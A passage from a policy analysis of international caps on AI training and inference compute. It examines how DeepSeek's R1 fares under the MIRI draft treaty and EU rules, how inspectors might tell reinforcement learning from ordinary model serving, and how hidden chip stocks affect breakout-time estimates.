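Better models can make large token budgets unnecessary. The newer models Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, solved the longest of these tasks almost every time within 2.5 million tokens. A weaker model can't always make up the difference by using more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that on a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress within a limit of 100 million tokens, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further.

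Mathematics gives the clearest comparison of a fixed budget with open-ended spending. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check.

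Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved five in all.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
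|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Reaching five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about 11 times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. The average cost per solution rose from $10,000 to $44,000. This is only a rough measure of what extra spending buys, because some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again and the attempts didn't follow one protocol. The main run accidentally provided a smaller but cleaner comparison. Epoch AI did not yet know Astra's prices and charged it at about half the real rate, so its failed attempts cost about $550 each under a nominal $300 limit. Astra also disproved conjecture 1 in that run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official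 score. With one attempt per conjecture, a limit of $300 therefore gave two solutions and a limit of about $550 gave three.

Extra spending also failed often. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. The two conjectures that Astra solved every time needed less than $300 each, so those results depended more on the model's ability than on the budget.

This is weak evidence about training caps, because the strongest model got the large budgets. Nobody reports how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done with $220,000. That experiment would test Ord's argument much better, because it would show whether spending more on inference can make up for having a weaker model.

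Other reports of AI solving hard mathematics are difficult to use because they give only the successes. OpenAI claimed in August that an early version of Astra had solved ten long-open problems for less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) points out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. These solutions show that AI could do more than it did within Epoch AI's budgets, but not whether the improvement came from a better model or a larger budget.

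### Falling prices under a fixed cap

Ord took some comfort from the cost of heavy inference, since a country that evaded a cap this way could run only a few copies of the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in response that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls fast enough that the burden may not last, which would weaken this protection.

Ruiloba Portilla collects several estimates of how fast inference prices are falling. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. Scher put it at about 82-fold. Price per token can mislead if a model uses more tokens to reach the same score, so Ruiloba Portilla's own median of 73-fold measures the cost of running a whole set of tests instead. The average is 32,000-fold, mostly because of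 o1, which was expensive and used many tokens. Leaving out the group of results that o1 distorts gives 27-fold.

Suppose an answer of a certain quality costs $10,000 today. If prices fall 27-fold a year, it would cost about $370 after one year and $14 after two. If they fall 73-fold a year, it would cost $137 and then less than $2. Even at 9-fold a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's rates, it would cost about $120 after two years. A use of inference that only a government or a large company can afford when a cap takes effect could therefore be affordable for almost anyone within a few years.

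A lower price lets more people reach the point at which extra tokens stop helping, but it doesn't raise that point. The two effects are easy to confuse because a model that gets more out of each token also makes a given result cheaper, and price data mixes such improvements with cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Raising the point takes better methods, including post-training that teaches a model to use longer reasoning, and a fixed cap on FLOP permits some of these methods.

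Inference prices would probably fall more slowly under a strict cap. The cheapest model that meets a given standard is usually a recent one, and developers may have trained it on the outputs of a larger model that the cap would forbid. Prices have also fallen because developers are training smaller models on more text. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models are shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that makes best use of training compute. But Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that cutting inference compute to a fifth this way takes about 16 times more training compute for the same performance. A developer already at the cap could not use that much, so it would have to accept a weaker model to get cheaper inference.

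Cheaper chips and better software for running models would still help, including with models whose weights are already public. The supply of inference is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so most of the increase came from more or faster chips and the rest from getting more agent work out of the same computing capacity.

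## Whether caps can be written to cover post-training and inference

The draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team is the most detailed published attempt to cap post-training, but its rules cover a project like R1 less clearly than one would think from the numbers alone.

### The draft treaty's limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, only four of which give compute thresholds. Those four are MIRI's draft, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (which Koopmanschap also worked on), *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

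| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI team's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

The rule in *A Narrow Path* would cover post-training however little compute it used. But a regulator would have to test each changed model to learn whether the change had increased its capability, and by then any more capable model would already exist.

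Post-training has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP because a cap on new runs does not affect the 50 to 100 models already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. That doesn't explain the specific number, and Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers best guesses that need more study. For a model like V3, 10²³ FLOP is about 3 percent of its pretraining compute.

The commentary on the treaty says the post-training limit is meant for models that predate the treaty, but the text defines post-training as any training run after a model's pretraining, which includes new models. Under a literal reading, a developer who pretrained a new model with almost 10²⁴ FLOP could add only 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning. That is less than a tenth of the total, while Ord's estimates imply that the best share is about a quarter.

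Both limits apply to each run, and the definitions don't specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. California's law counts the compute used for later changes toward the original training run's total. A treaty would need a similar rule.

For runs between 10²² FLOP and the banned sizes, a developer must submit its code, training data and a FLOP estimate before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only training methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. For post-training, this approval process may matter more than the ban, because many useful runs are far smaller than 10²³ FLOP.

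The rule on registering clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents applies regardless of what the chips are used for. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit to a declared site, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. A set of chips also counts as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, even if the chips are slow.

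The research ban covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers training spread over many sites and the design of better AI chips. It is unclear whether the ban covers better ways of using a finished model. The article refers to training methods, and the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. But the commentary says the ban needs to include advances in inference algorithms. Negotiators would have to choose, because software for running agents can improve results without changing weights.

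### R1 under the post-training limit

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model with public weights trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so R1 is the kind of project the post-training limit is meant to cover. DeepSeek reported R1's compute in chip-hours, so comparing it with the limit requires converting to FLOP.

The draft's estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days gives one possible conversion from chip-hours to FLOP, about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. That is more than three times the rate V3's pretraining achieved. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions about speed "realistic but optimistic". The table treats DeepSeek's H800s as H100s.

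| Part of R1's post-training | Chip-hours | FLOP at V3's achieved speed | FLOP at the draft's assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Final R1 run | 41,000 | 5 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Everything, including data for fine-tuning | 147,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ |

At V3's achieved speed, the whole pipeline exceeds the limit, while the final run uses about half the limit. Whether R1 complies then depends on whether R1-Zero's training counts. R1-Zero supplied R1 with training data but no weights. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, so training R1-Zero looks like a separate run on a separate model, and R1 would comply.

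R1-Zero was also post-training of V3-Base, so it would still have to meet the limit as a separate run. At 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, it exceeds the limit by less than the error in the conversion. At the draft's assumed speed, each run exceeds the limit by itself, so it doesn't matter whether they are counted together.

A third way to count fits the treaty text best, because the draft defines FLOP by the number of mathematical operations done, not by how long the chips were busy. By that count, R1-Zero's training took around 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the limit. A country could legally repeat the project with the inspectors' approval, and a slightly lower estimate would put it below the threshold for needing approval.

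So the same training run is either a clear violation or well within the limit, depending on how the compute is counted. Writing the limit in chip-hours would remove most of this uncertainty, because inspectors can count chips and days directly. The draft's 10²³ FLOP is about 28,000 H100-hours at the speed the draft assumes and about 90,000 at the speed V3 achieved. R1-Zero used more than either amount. A limit in H100-equivalent hours would also adjust for faster chips. But it would penalise developers whose software wastes chip time, and it would get looser as developers learned to waste less.

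The fine-tuning that gave V3-Base most of R1's ability in mathematics took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft's threshold for monitoring. No plausible way of counting the fine-tuning compute alone would cover this step, so a rule would have to count the compute used to produce the training data as well, or control the data itself.

### How the European Union counts training compute

European rules count some of the compute used to produce training data. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer has to add up the compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model.

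This only partly settles whether the compute used for R1-Zero counts. DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours to make the fine-tuning data, and those clearly count. Training R1-Zero took 20 times as many, and their status is less clear, because the training wasn't data generation in the narrow sense but the data would not have existed without it. The answer doesn't affect whether R1 reaches the "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because V3's pretraining and all of R1's post-training come to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of that.

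There is also a lower threshold, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose AI and its developer has basic duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives it as 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. It describes this as the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters (weights) on a large dataset. The Commission's consultation paper had suggested 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

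The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects a change this large when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

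If another company had made R1 from V3, it would not have become a provider, even though it had turned a chatbot into a model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics. R1's post-training took at most 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the achieved speed, while the threshold, a third of V3's pretraining compute, is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company did not know V3's training compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same post-training would use up to about five times that amount.

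Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed what open models could do by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. In the guidelines, the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

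Reaching the threshold usually has limited consequences. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company's duties, such as documentation and a summary of training data, then cover only its own modification. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission.

Developers have started to publish the calculation. Chen and colleagues used the guidelines' hardware-based method for Thomson, their retrained version of an Alibaba model. The formula is

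C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed and U is the average share of that speed. They applied it to each stage separately and added the results. In the table, the reinforcement-learning rows include 32 chips that ran other models to score the attempts.

| Stage of Thomson's training | Chips | Share of maximum speed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
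| Continued pretraining | 128 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 66% | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 240 | 35% | 4.3 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 256 | 56% | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Total | | | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Chen and colleagues counted the 32 scoring chips in full, even though those chips changed no weights. This is a useful precedent because it treats inference inside a reinforcement-learning run as part of training. By this method, reinforcement learning made up about 44 percent of the total compute, whereas R1 needed only a few percent as much compute as V3's pretraining. The comparison makes Thomson's share look larger, though, because its total leaves out the original pretraining, which Alibaba had already done.

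The formula's weak point is U. Chen and colleagues estimated it from training a smaller model, and their estimate for the first reinforcement-learning stage was 35 percent, plus or minus 16.5 points. If the chips ran at full speed throughout, the total would be 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At a flat 30 percent, which Chen and colleagues describe as a conservative assumption, it would be about 2.1 × 10²³, so the range is threefold even for one well-documented run. Their 85 percent for continued pretraining is also much higher than the 23 percent that DeepSeek achieved with V3. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a chip can be busy nearly all the time and still do far less arithmetic than its maximum.

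*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, used measured average speeds for each phase. Post-training took about 4,000 of the project's 250,000 chip-hours. According to the report, chips run well below their maximum speed in this phase because the model generates text one token at a time, the chips often stop to synchronise, and the batches are small. This supports reading R1's figures to mean that its chips did little arithmetic for the time they were occupied.

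Chen and colleagues point out that even Thomson's figure at full speed is far below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. However, it is more than four times the draft treaty's post-training limit, and reinforcement learning alone was about twice that limit. A FLOP limit cannot distinguish a project like this, aimed mainly at legal, tax and news work, from an attempt to build a more dangerous model. To address this, the draft would allow its technical body to approve exceptions for safe uses.

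The European threshold may also rise further above the compute used to train models like R1. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, because the compute of frontier runs has doubled about every six months. The AI Act allows changes to the threshold but sets no formula for them. Raising it makes sense for a law meant to pick out the largest models, but if reinforcement learning keeps making smaller models more capable, a higher threshold would miss more of the capable ones.

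### Rules for inference

None of the rules so far limits the compute used to run a finished model. Ansari found that the European, American and British regimes place no obligations on inference, and lists twenty measures that could fill the gap, rating how close each is to use. Fifteen get the top rating, which means a major provider already uses the underlying technology. This selection covers the measures most relevant to a cap.

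| Measure | Use in a cap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request, with reasoning tokens separate | Measures inference compute | In use |
| Verified accounts and request records | Shows who is using it | In use |
| Limits on each customer's rate of use | Restricts heavy use | In use |
| Licences for each deployment | Controls who may run a model | In use |
| Secure hardware that certifies which model ran | Checks the provider's report | 2 to 3 years |
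| Mathematical proofs that a given model produced an answer | Checks the report without revealing the model or the question | 5 to 10 years |
| Energy metering for each request | Checks reported compute against power use | Speculative |

A government could require the measures in the first four rows now, at least from commercial providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report reasoning tokens separately. Measuring inference is therefore easier than choosing the limit.

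The draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP would work poorly as a cap on inference. For a model of R1's size, it is about ten million answers of 8,000 tokens. A popular chatbot can produce that many in a day, so capping a model's total inference at that level would shut down ordinary services. The same compute is enough for about 1,600 attempts at a single task with 50 million tokens each, the largest token budget in AISI's hacking tests, so a cap per task at that level would hardly affect anyone. A useful limit would have to be far below the training thresholds, apply to each customer or project, and leave room for legitimate heavy users such as mathematicians. The regulator would also have to define where one task ends and another begins.

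Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training, but the exchange rate varies so much between tasks that one official rate would be wrong for most uses.

These measures also depend on an honest provider. Ansari tested each against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, at three levels of skill and resources. The high readiness ratings hold only when the provider cooperates and users have low to medium capability. No measure was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Four of the seven measures for verifying a provider's reports are in use, but they cover things like records of an agent's tool use and citations. The three that could prove which computation took place are still years away.

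The ratings are rough. Ansari assigned them, and a second person checked seven of the twenty, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. They also apply only to commercial services, not to someone running R1 on their own computers. The finding about states doesn't depend on the exact ratings, however, because a state that runs the service also controls the meters.

Domestic law could feasibly require token counts, verified accounts and rate limits, which could reduce heavy misuse through commercial services. These measures would do little for a treaty whose main concern is another government. Under such a treaty, the only inference limit an outsider could check would be a limit on chips.

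### Telling reinforcement learning from ordinary service

The draft treaty allows countries to keep running existing models in declared data centres, so inspectors have to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model there. Undeclared chips are a separate problem. The draft's methods for checking declared sites include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, monitoring built into the chips, and records of what the operator ran. Koopmanschap and Barten found on-site inspectors in seven of the eight proposals they examined.

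The draft's article on chip use doesn't discuss reinforcement learning. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so slower connections between chips might not stop this kind of training. Thomson's chips ran at an estimated 35 and 56 percent of maximum speed in its two stages, with wide margins of error, so load alone would not reliably identify it.

Inspectors would need to find out whether the weights change. A service can use the same weights for weeks, but R1-Zero's training had about 650 rounds of 18 minutes, and the chips would presumably have loaded new weights for each round. An operator could declare its weights when it starts a service, and inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Inspectors could then check the fingerprint at random times to see whether the chips were still running the declared model.

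Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work on equipment they trust, using the declared weights and the operator's log of questions, answers and settings. If the answers didn't match, either the declared weights or the log would be false. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change an answer, so the rules would have to specify how close a match must be. Koopmanschap and Barten found this kind of check in three of the eight proposals, including MIRI's draft.

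A matching answer proves which model wrote it, but not what the operator did with it. The same text could go to a customer or become training data for another model, so inspectors would need to follow the outputs. In ordinary service, each request comes from a customer's account and the answer goes back to that account. In reinforcement learning, the answers go to a program that scores them, then to chips that update the weights. When a developer makes synthetic data, the answers go into storage.

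Storage alone proves little, because providers keep outputs for legitimate reasons. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out. A treaty would need to specify how long operators may keep outputs and who may copy them to a site that trains models. The draft already allows limits on the connection between chips and the rest of a data centre. Inspectors could use that power to separate the chips serving customers from any chips approved for training, then monitor the traffic between them.

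If these checks still leave doubt, the draft requires the operator to turn the chips off until inspectors have enough assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten consider control of declared chips technically achievable largely because someone can always cut the power to a known building. That may be enough to stop forbidden training, but permitted services would then depend on how well inspectors can recognise reinforcement learning. If they can't, enforcing the treaty means either shutting down the services it was supposed to protect or accepting the risk of forbidden training.

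The checks are also intrusive. To rerun answers, inspectors need the weights, or access to a machine that holds them, and customers' questions, which may include medical records, legal advice and company secrets. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. Approving a training run would let both American and Chinese inspectors see a developer's code and data, including the problems and scoring methods that make its reinforcement learning work.

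The draft includes measures to limit the damage. Inspectors would work under supervision, the site would log their access to training data, and they could not take away data or storage devices. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see this as unfair. Inspectors would also have the least access to the sites that rivals may distrust most.

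Secure hardware could reduce the conflict between inspection and customer privacy, because it can certify which program and weights ran without showing an inspector the customer's question. Nvidia documents such a feature for its H100 and B200 chips, but Ansari found that none of the four providers in the study offered it through its ordinary model service. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip monitoring able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Until such monitoring exists, they expect that inspectors will have to be on site or the chips will have to stay off.

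Arms-control treaties offer only a partial model for monitoring caps on post-training and inference. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory, but they could not enter the factory. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring from outside a data centre would give clues but not reasonable assurance. The START I treaty is a closer model, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during tests. But that data belonged to the two governments, while an AI service's records would also contain private questions from people in other countries.

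## How these routes change breakout times estimated from chip counts

Inspectors don't have to make cheating impossible if they can detect it early enough for other countries to respond. How early they must detect it depends on breakout time, which analysts usually estimate by counting chips. Reinforcement learning and heavy inference both make that estimate less reliable, and they affect open and secret breakouts differently.

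In an open breakout, a country expels the inspectors and uses all its chips for the forbidden project. Other countries know from the first day, but the project may succeed before they can react. In a secret breakout, the country uses hidden chips or quietly misuses declared ones. It has far fewer chips, but it can continue until someone notices.

### The simple estimate

The usual calculation is

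time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last two factors together had a measured value of about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour in V3's pretraining. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times California's threshold, takes about 455 million chip-hours. A country openly using 500,000 chips would finish in about 38 days, while one using 10,000 hidden chips would need about five years.

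For a run this large, chip counts give fairly good estimates of breakout time, at least at first. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a country that waited two years would need only a ninth as much, and 10,000 chips could finish the training in about seven months.

The table applies the same division to smaller jobs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek used 512 chips for R1. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could keep 16 chips without registering them.

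| Job | Chip-hours | 10,000 chips | 512 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 455 million | 5 years | 100 years | over 3,000 years |
| Pretraining V3 | 2.66 million | 11 days | 7 months | 19 years |
| All of R1's post-training | 147,000 | 15 hours | 12 days | 1 year |
| Fine-tuning V3-Base on R1's 800,000 examples | 2,700 | 16 minutes | 5 hours | 7 days |

A group of 512 chips would need a century for the large run but less than two weeks to repeat all of R1's post-training. Even 16 chips would be fast enough to do that post-training in about a year, but they wouldn't have enough memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and V3's 671 billion weights take up more than that at two bytes each, before counting anything else that must be stored during training.

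Dividing by the number of chips also assumes that more chips always make the work go faster. In reinforcement learning, each round of attempts uses weights updated in the previous round, so the rounds must run in sequence. R1-Zero's training had about 650 rounds, and the longest attempt in a round could take 11 minutes to write. If every round waits for its longest attempt, the training takes at least five days, however many chips the country has. The country could shorten this by limiting the length of attempts or updating the weights before all of them finish, but the 15-hour estimate is too low for the method DeepSeek used.

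### Where the time goes when the final run is short

For a country that starts from public weights, the final training run therefore no longer determines the breakout time. The work before that run, starting with experiments, probably takes longer. Khatri and colleagues' scaling study used nearly three times as many chip-hours as all of R1's post-training, mostly on a model far smaller than R1. Thomson's developers estimated that their whole project cost about 90 times as much as the final run. If experiments for R1 had used chips in the same proportion, they would have taken about 13 million chip-hours, which is 55 days on 10,000 chips or three years on 512. That is probably an upper limit, because Thomson spent much of its money on people and software.

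A larger stock of chips shortens this stage only partly, because researchers need the results of one experiment to choose the next.

The country also needs problems to train on and ways to score the results, and people have to build both for longer tasks such as AI research. Chip counts don't include any of this, or the know-how, though published recipes supply some of the know-how.

Much of this preparation can happen before the country breaks any rule. Collecting mathematics problems is ordinary work, and many tests on small models would fall below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. A country that has prepared its problems, code and scoring methods has a shorter breakout time than an unprepared country with the same chips. The draft's ban on some AI research would prevent this preparation only if inspectors could enforce it.

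### Chips that a count of training chips misses

A chip count for reinforcement learning should include more than the fast chips with fast connections that suit pretraining, because generating rollouts is ordinary inference, which can run on other chips in other places.

Updating the weights can take little compute. For R1-Zero, it took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's accounting and DeepSeek's published settings. At the efficiency of V3's pretraining, that is about 2,900 chip-hours, so 100 well-connected chips could do it in about 29 hours of computing time. The country could spread the work of generating the 5.3 million attempts over whatever inference chips it had.

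The two groups of chips would still need to exchange data. The attempts are text, perhaps 100 or 200 megabytes a round. The updated weights are about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, and every inference site needs a new copy each round. At DeepSeek's pace of one round every 18 minutes, sending the weights takes a steady 5 gigabits per second to each site, which ordinary links between data centres can carry.

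A strict limit on a declared site's data connections would stop its rollout chips from receiving new weights from a hidden site, provided the limit covered incoming data. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes monitored data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Such a limit would not affect hidden inference chips.

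Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules that restrict arithmetic speed. The H100 is between 3.3 and 6.69 times faster in the number formats used for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. IFP's *The H20 Problem* counted orders from three Chinese firms for more than 1.3 million H20s. At those ratios, 1.3 million H20s have the arithmetic speed of between 190,000 and 390,000 H100s.

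That conversion is reasonable for pretraining but probably too low for rollouts. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text one token at a time, and the H20 has fast memory. If an H20 generated rollouts as fast as an H100, the 1.3 million chips would count as 1.3 million H100s for that part of the work, three to seven times more than their arithmetic speed implies. The real factor would vary with the model and the software.

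Large-scale training across many sites still looks difficult. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the largest successful decentralised training run, which used specialised AI chips, reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. He also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist secretly.

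This is good evidence against a hidden frontier pretraining run but much weaker evidence against hidden post-training. If a frontier run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1 percent of it is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the total for R1's post-training even when counted by chip time. Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide between sites than pretraining.

### What a small hidden stock can run

Ord points out that a cheating country that relies on heavy inference can run only a few copies of its model. This limit matters most in a secret breakout, where chips are scarce.

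The table gives rough estimates of this effect. An H800 serving DeepSeek's models can generate about 1,850 tokens a second, and AISI found that agents need billions of tokens for hacking tasks that take a skilled person a week. The table assumes 1 billion tokens per task, or 100 billion for a weaker model that compensates with a hundred times more inference.

| Chips | Week-long tasks done per week, at 1 billion tokens each | At 100 billion tokens each |
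|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 560,000 | 5,600 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 |
| 512 | 570 | 6 |
| 16 | 18 | 0.2 |

In an open breakout, a country with 500,000 chips could do the work of thousands of skilled people even with the inefficient model, while a secret project with 512 chips could do the work of six. These figures depend on an efficient service and on a token count from one kind of task, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The ratio between the rows would stay the same.

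How much protection this gives depends on what the country wants to do. Finding one serious weakness in another country's computer systems may take only a few successful attempts, while replacing a large research staff takes many copies of a model working all the time. The protection also weakens as software improves, though cheaper and faster chips would help a hidden project less than others, because buying them could expose it.

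### Plan A's estimate of a hidden Chinese project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate a hidden stock of chips. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, move their chips to data centres that each side can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

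Most chips are in very large data centres, and inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States carried out its part competently. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the hidden stock would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

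The group's median is about 1.5 million, before accounting for the chance of discovery. In the version of the story where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent, the top of the range.

By the simple estimate, 200,000 chips would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months, and 1.5 million would finish it in less than two weeks. Yet Alexander reports that the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

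The estimates are consistent because they concern different goals. A hidden project could train a model like the best of 2026 fairly soon. Going much further takes years of research, and the group considers compute a main driver of research progress. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario are used for AI research, which is 200 times what the hidden project has. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports the group's rule that ten times more compute makes AI research about five times faster once AI systems do most of it. If the rule also holds in reverse, a project with a 200th of the compute would be about 40 times slower on its own, though leaked methods would make up some of the difference.

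So the decade is an estimate of research time, and it is little reassurance about a lower cap. If an agreement were meant to keep every country below the level of 2026's best models, 200,000 hidden chips would be far more than enough to train a model at that level.

One weakness of the estimate is that Plan A requires developers to publish their research, so a hidden project could read it. Plan A acknowledges this and argues that methods, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects, which is one reason it lets compute grow while slowing the development of new methods. But a critic asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the methods that the agreement forbids, and the plan depends on rediscovery taking a long time.

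Readers of the scenario gave other reasons a hidden project would be weaker. One understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs a decade and can't buy replacements would lose many of its chips. The same reader thought spies would have an over 70 percent chance of uncovering a hidden project in a world that took the danger seriously enough to dismantle its chip industry. That estimate was an intuition about a different plan, and nobody has offered data for either claim. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to speak for the authors also says a secret project would struggle to stay hidden.

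The reader wanted governments to destroy chips, chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that an open breakout would require 10 to 20 years of rebuilding. One of the scenario's authors replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more. Under Plan A, such a project is tiny compared with the permitted data centres. Without those data centres, it could be the most advanced in the world, and after some years of better methods it might be close to automating AI research.

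A country can also combine hidden and permitted chips. The same reader described a country that secretly builds a stronger AI, uses it to plan the seizure of a few percent of the permitted chips, and then runs the AI on the seized chips. The breakout would be secret while the country was short of chips and open only at the end, so an estimate based only on the hidden chips would greatly overstate the breakout time.

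### Gan's shrinking window

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how breakout time changes while an agreement is in force. The model starts with a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. Gan asks how long the follower would take to reach the leader's frozen position, and calls this the catch-up time.

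The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. In a simplified version with constant research speed, its progress each month is

a + δ × gap

where a is its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying. Suppose the gap is 6 units, δ is 0.13 and a is 0.2. The follower begins by covering about 1 unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from copying. When the gap has shrunk to 3 units, copying supplies only 0.4, and progress falls to 0.6 units a month. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months, twice as long as the original lead.

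In the full model, compute doubles every six months even during the pause, because data centre construction continues. Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each year of waiting would double the speed of the follower's own research.

| Months into the pause | Compute, compared with the start | Catch-up time, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.0 |
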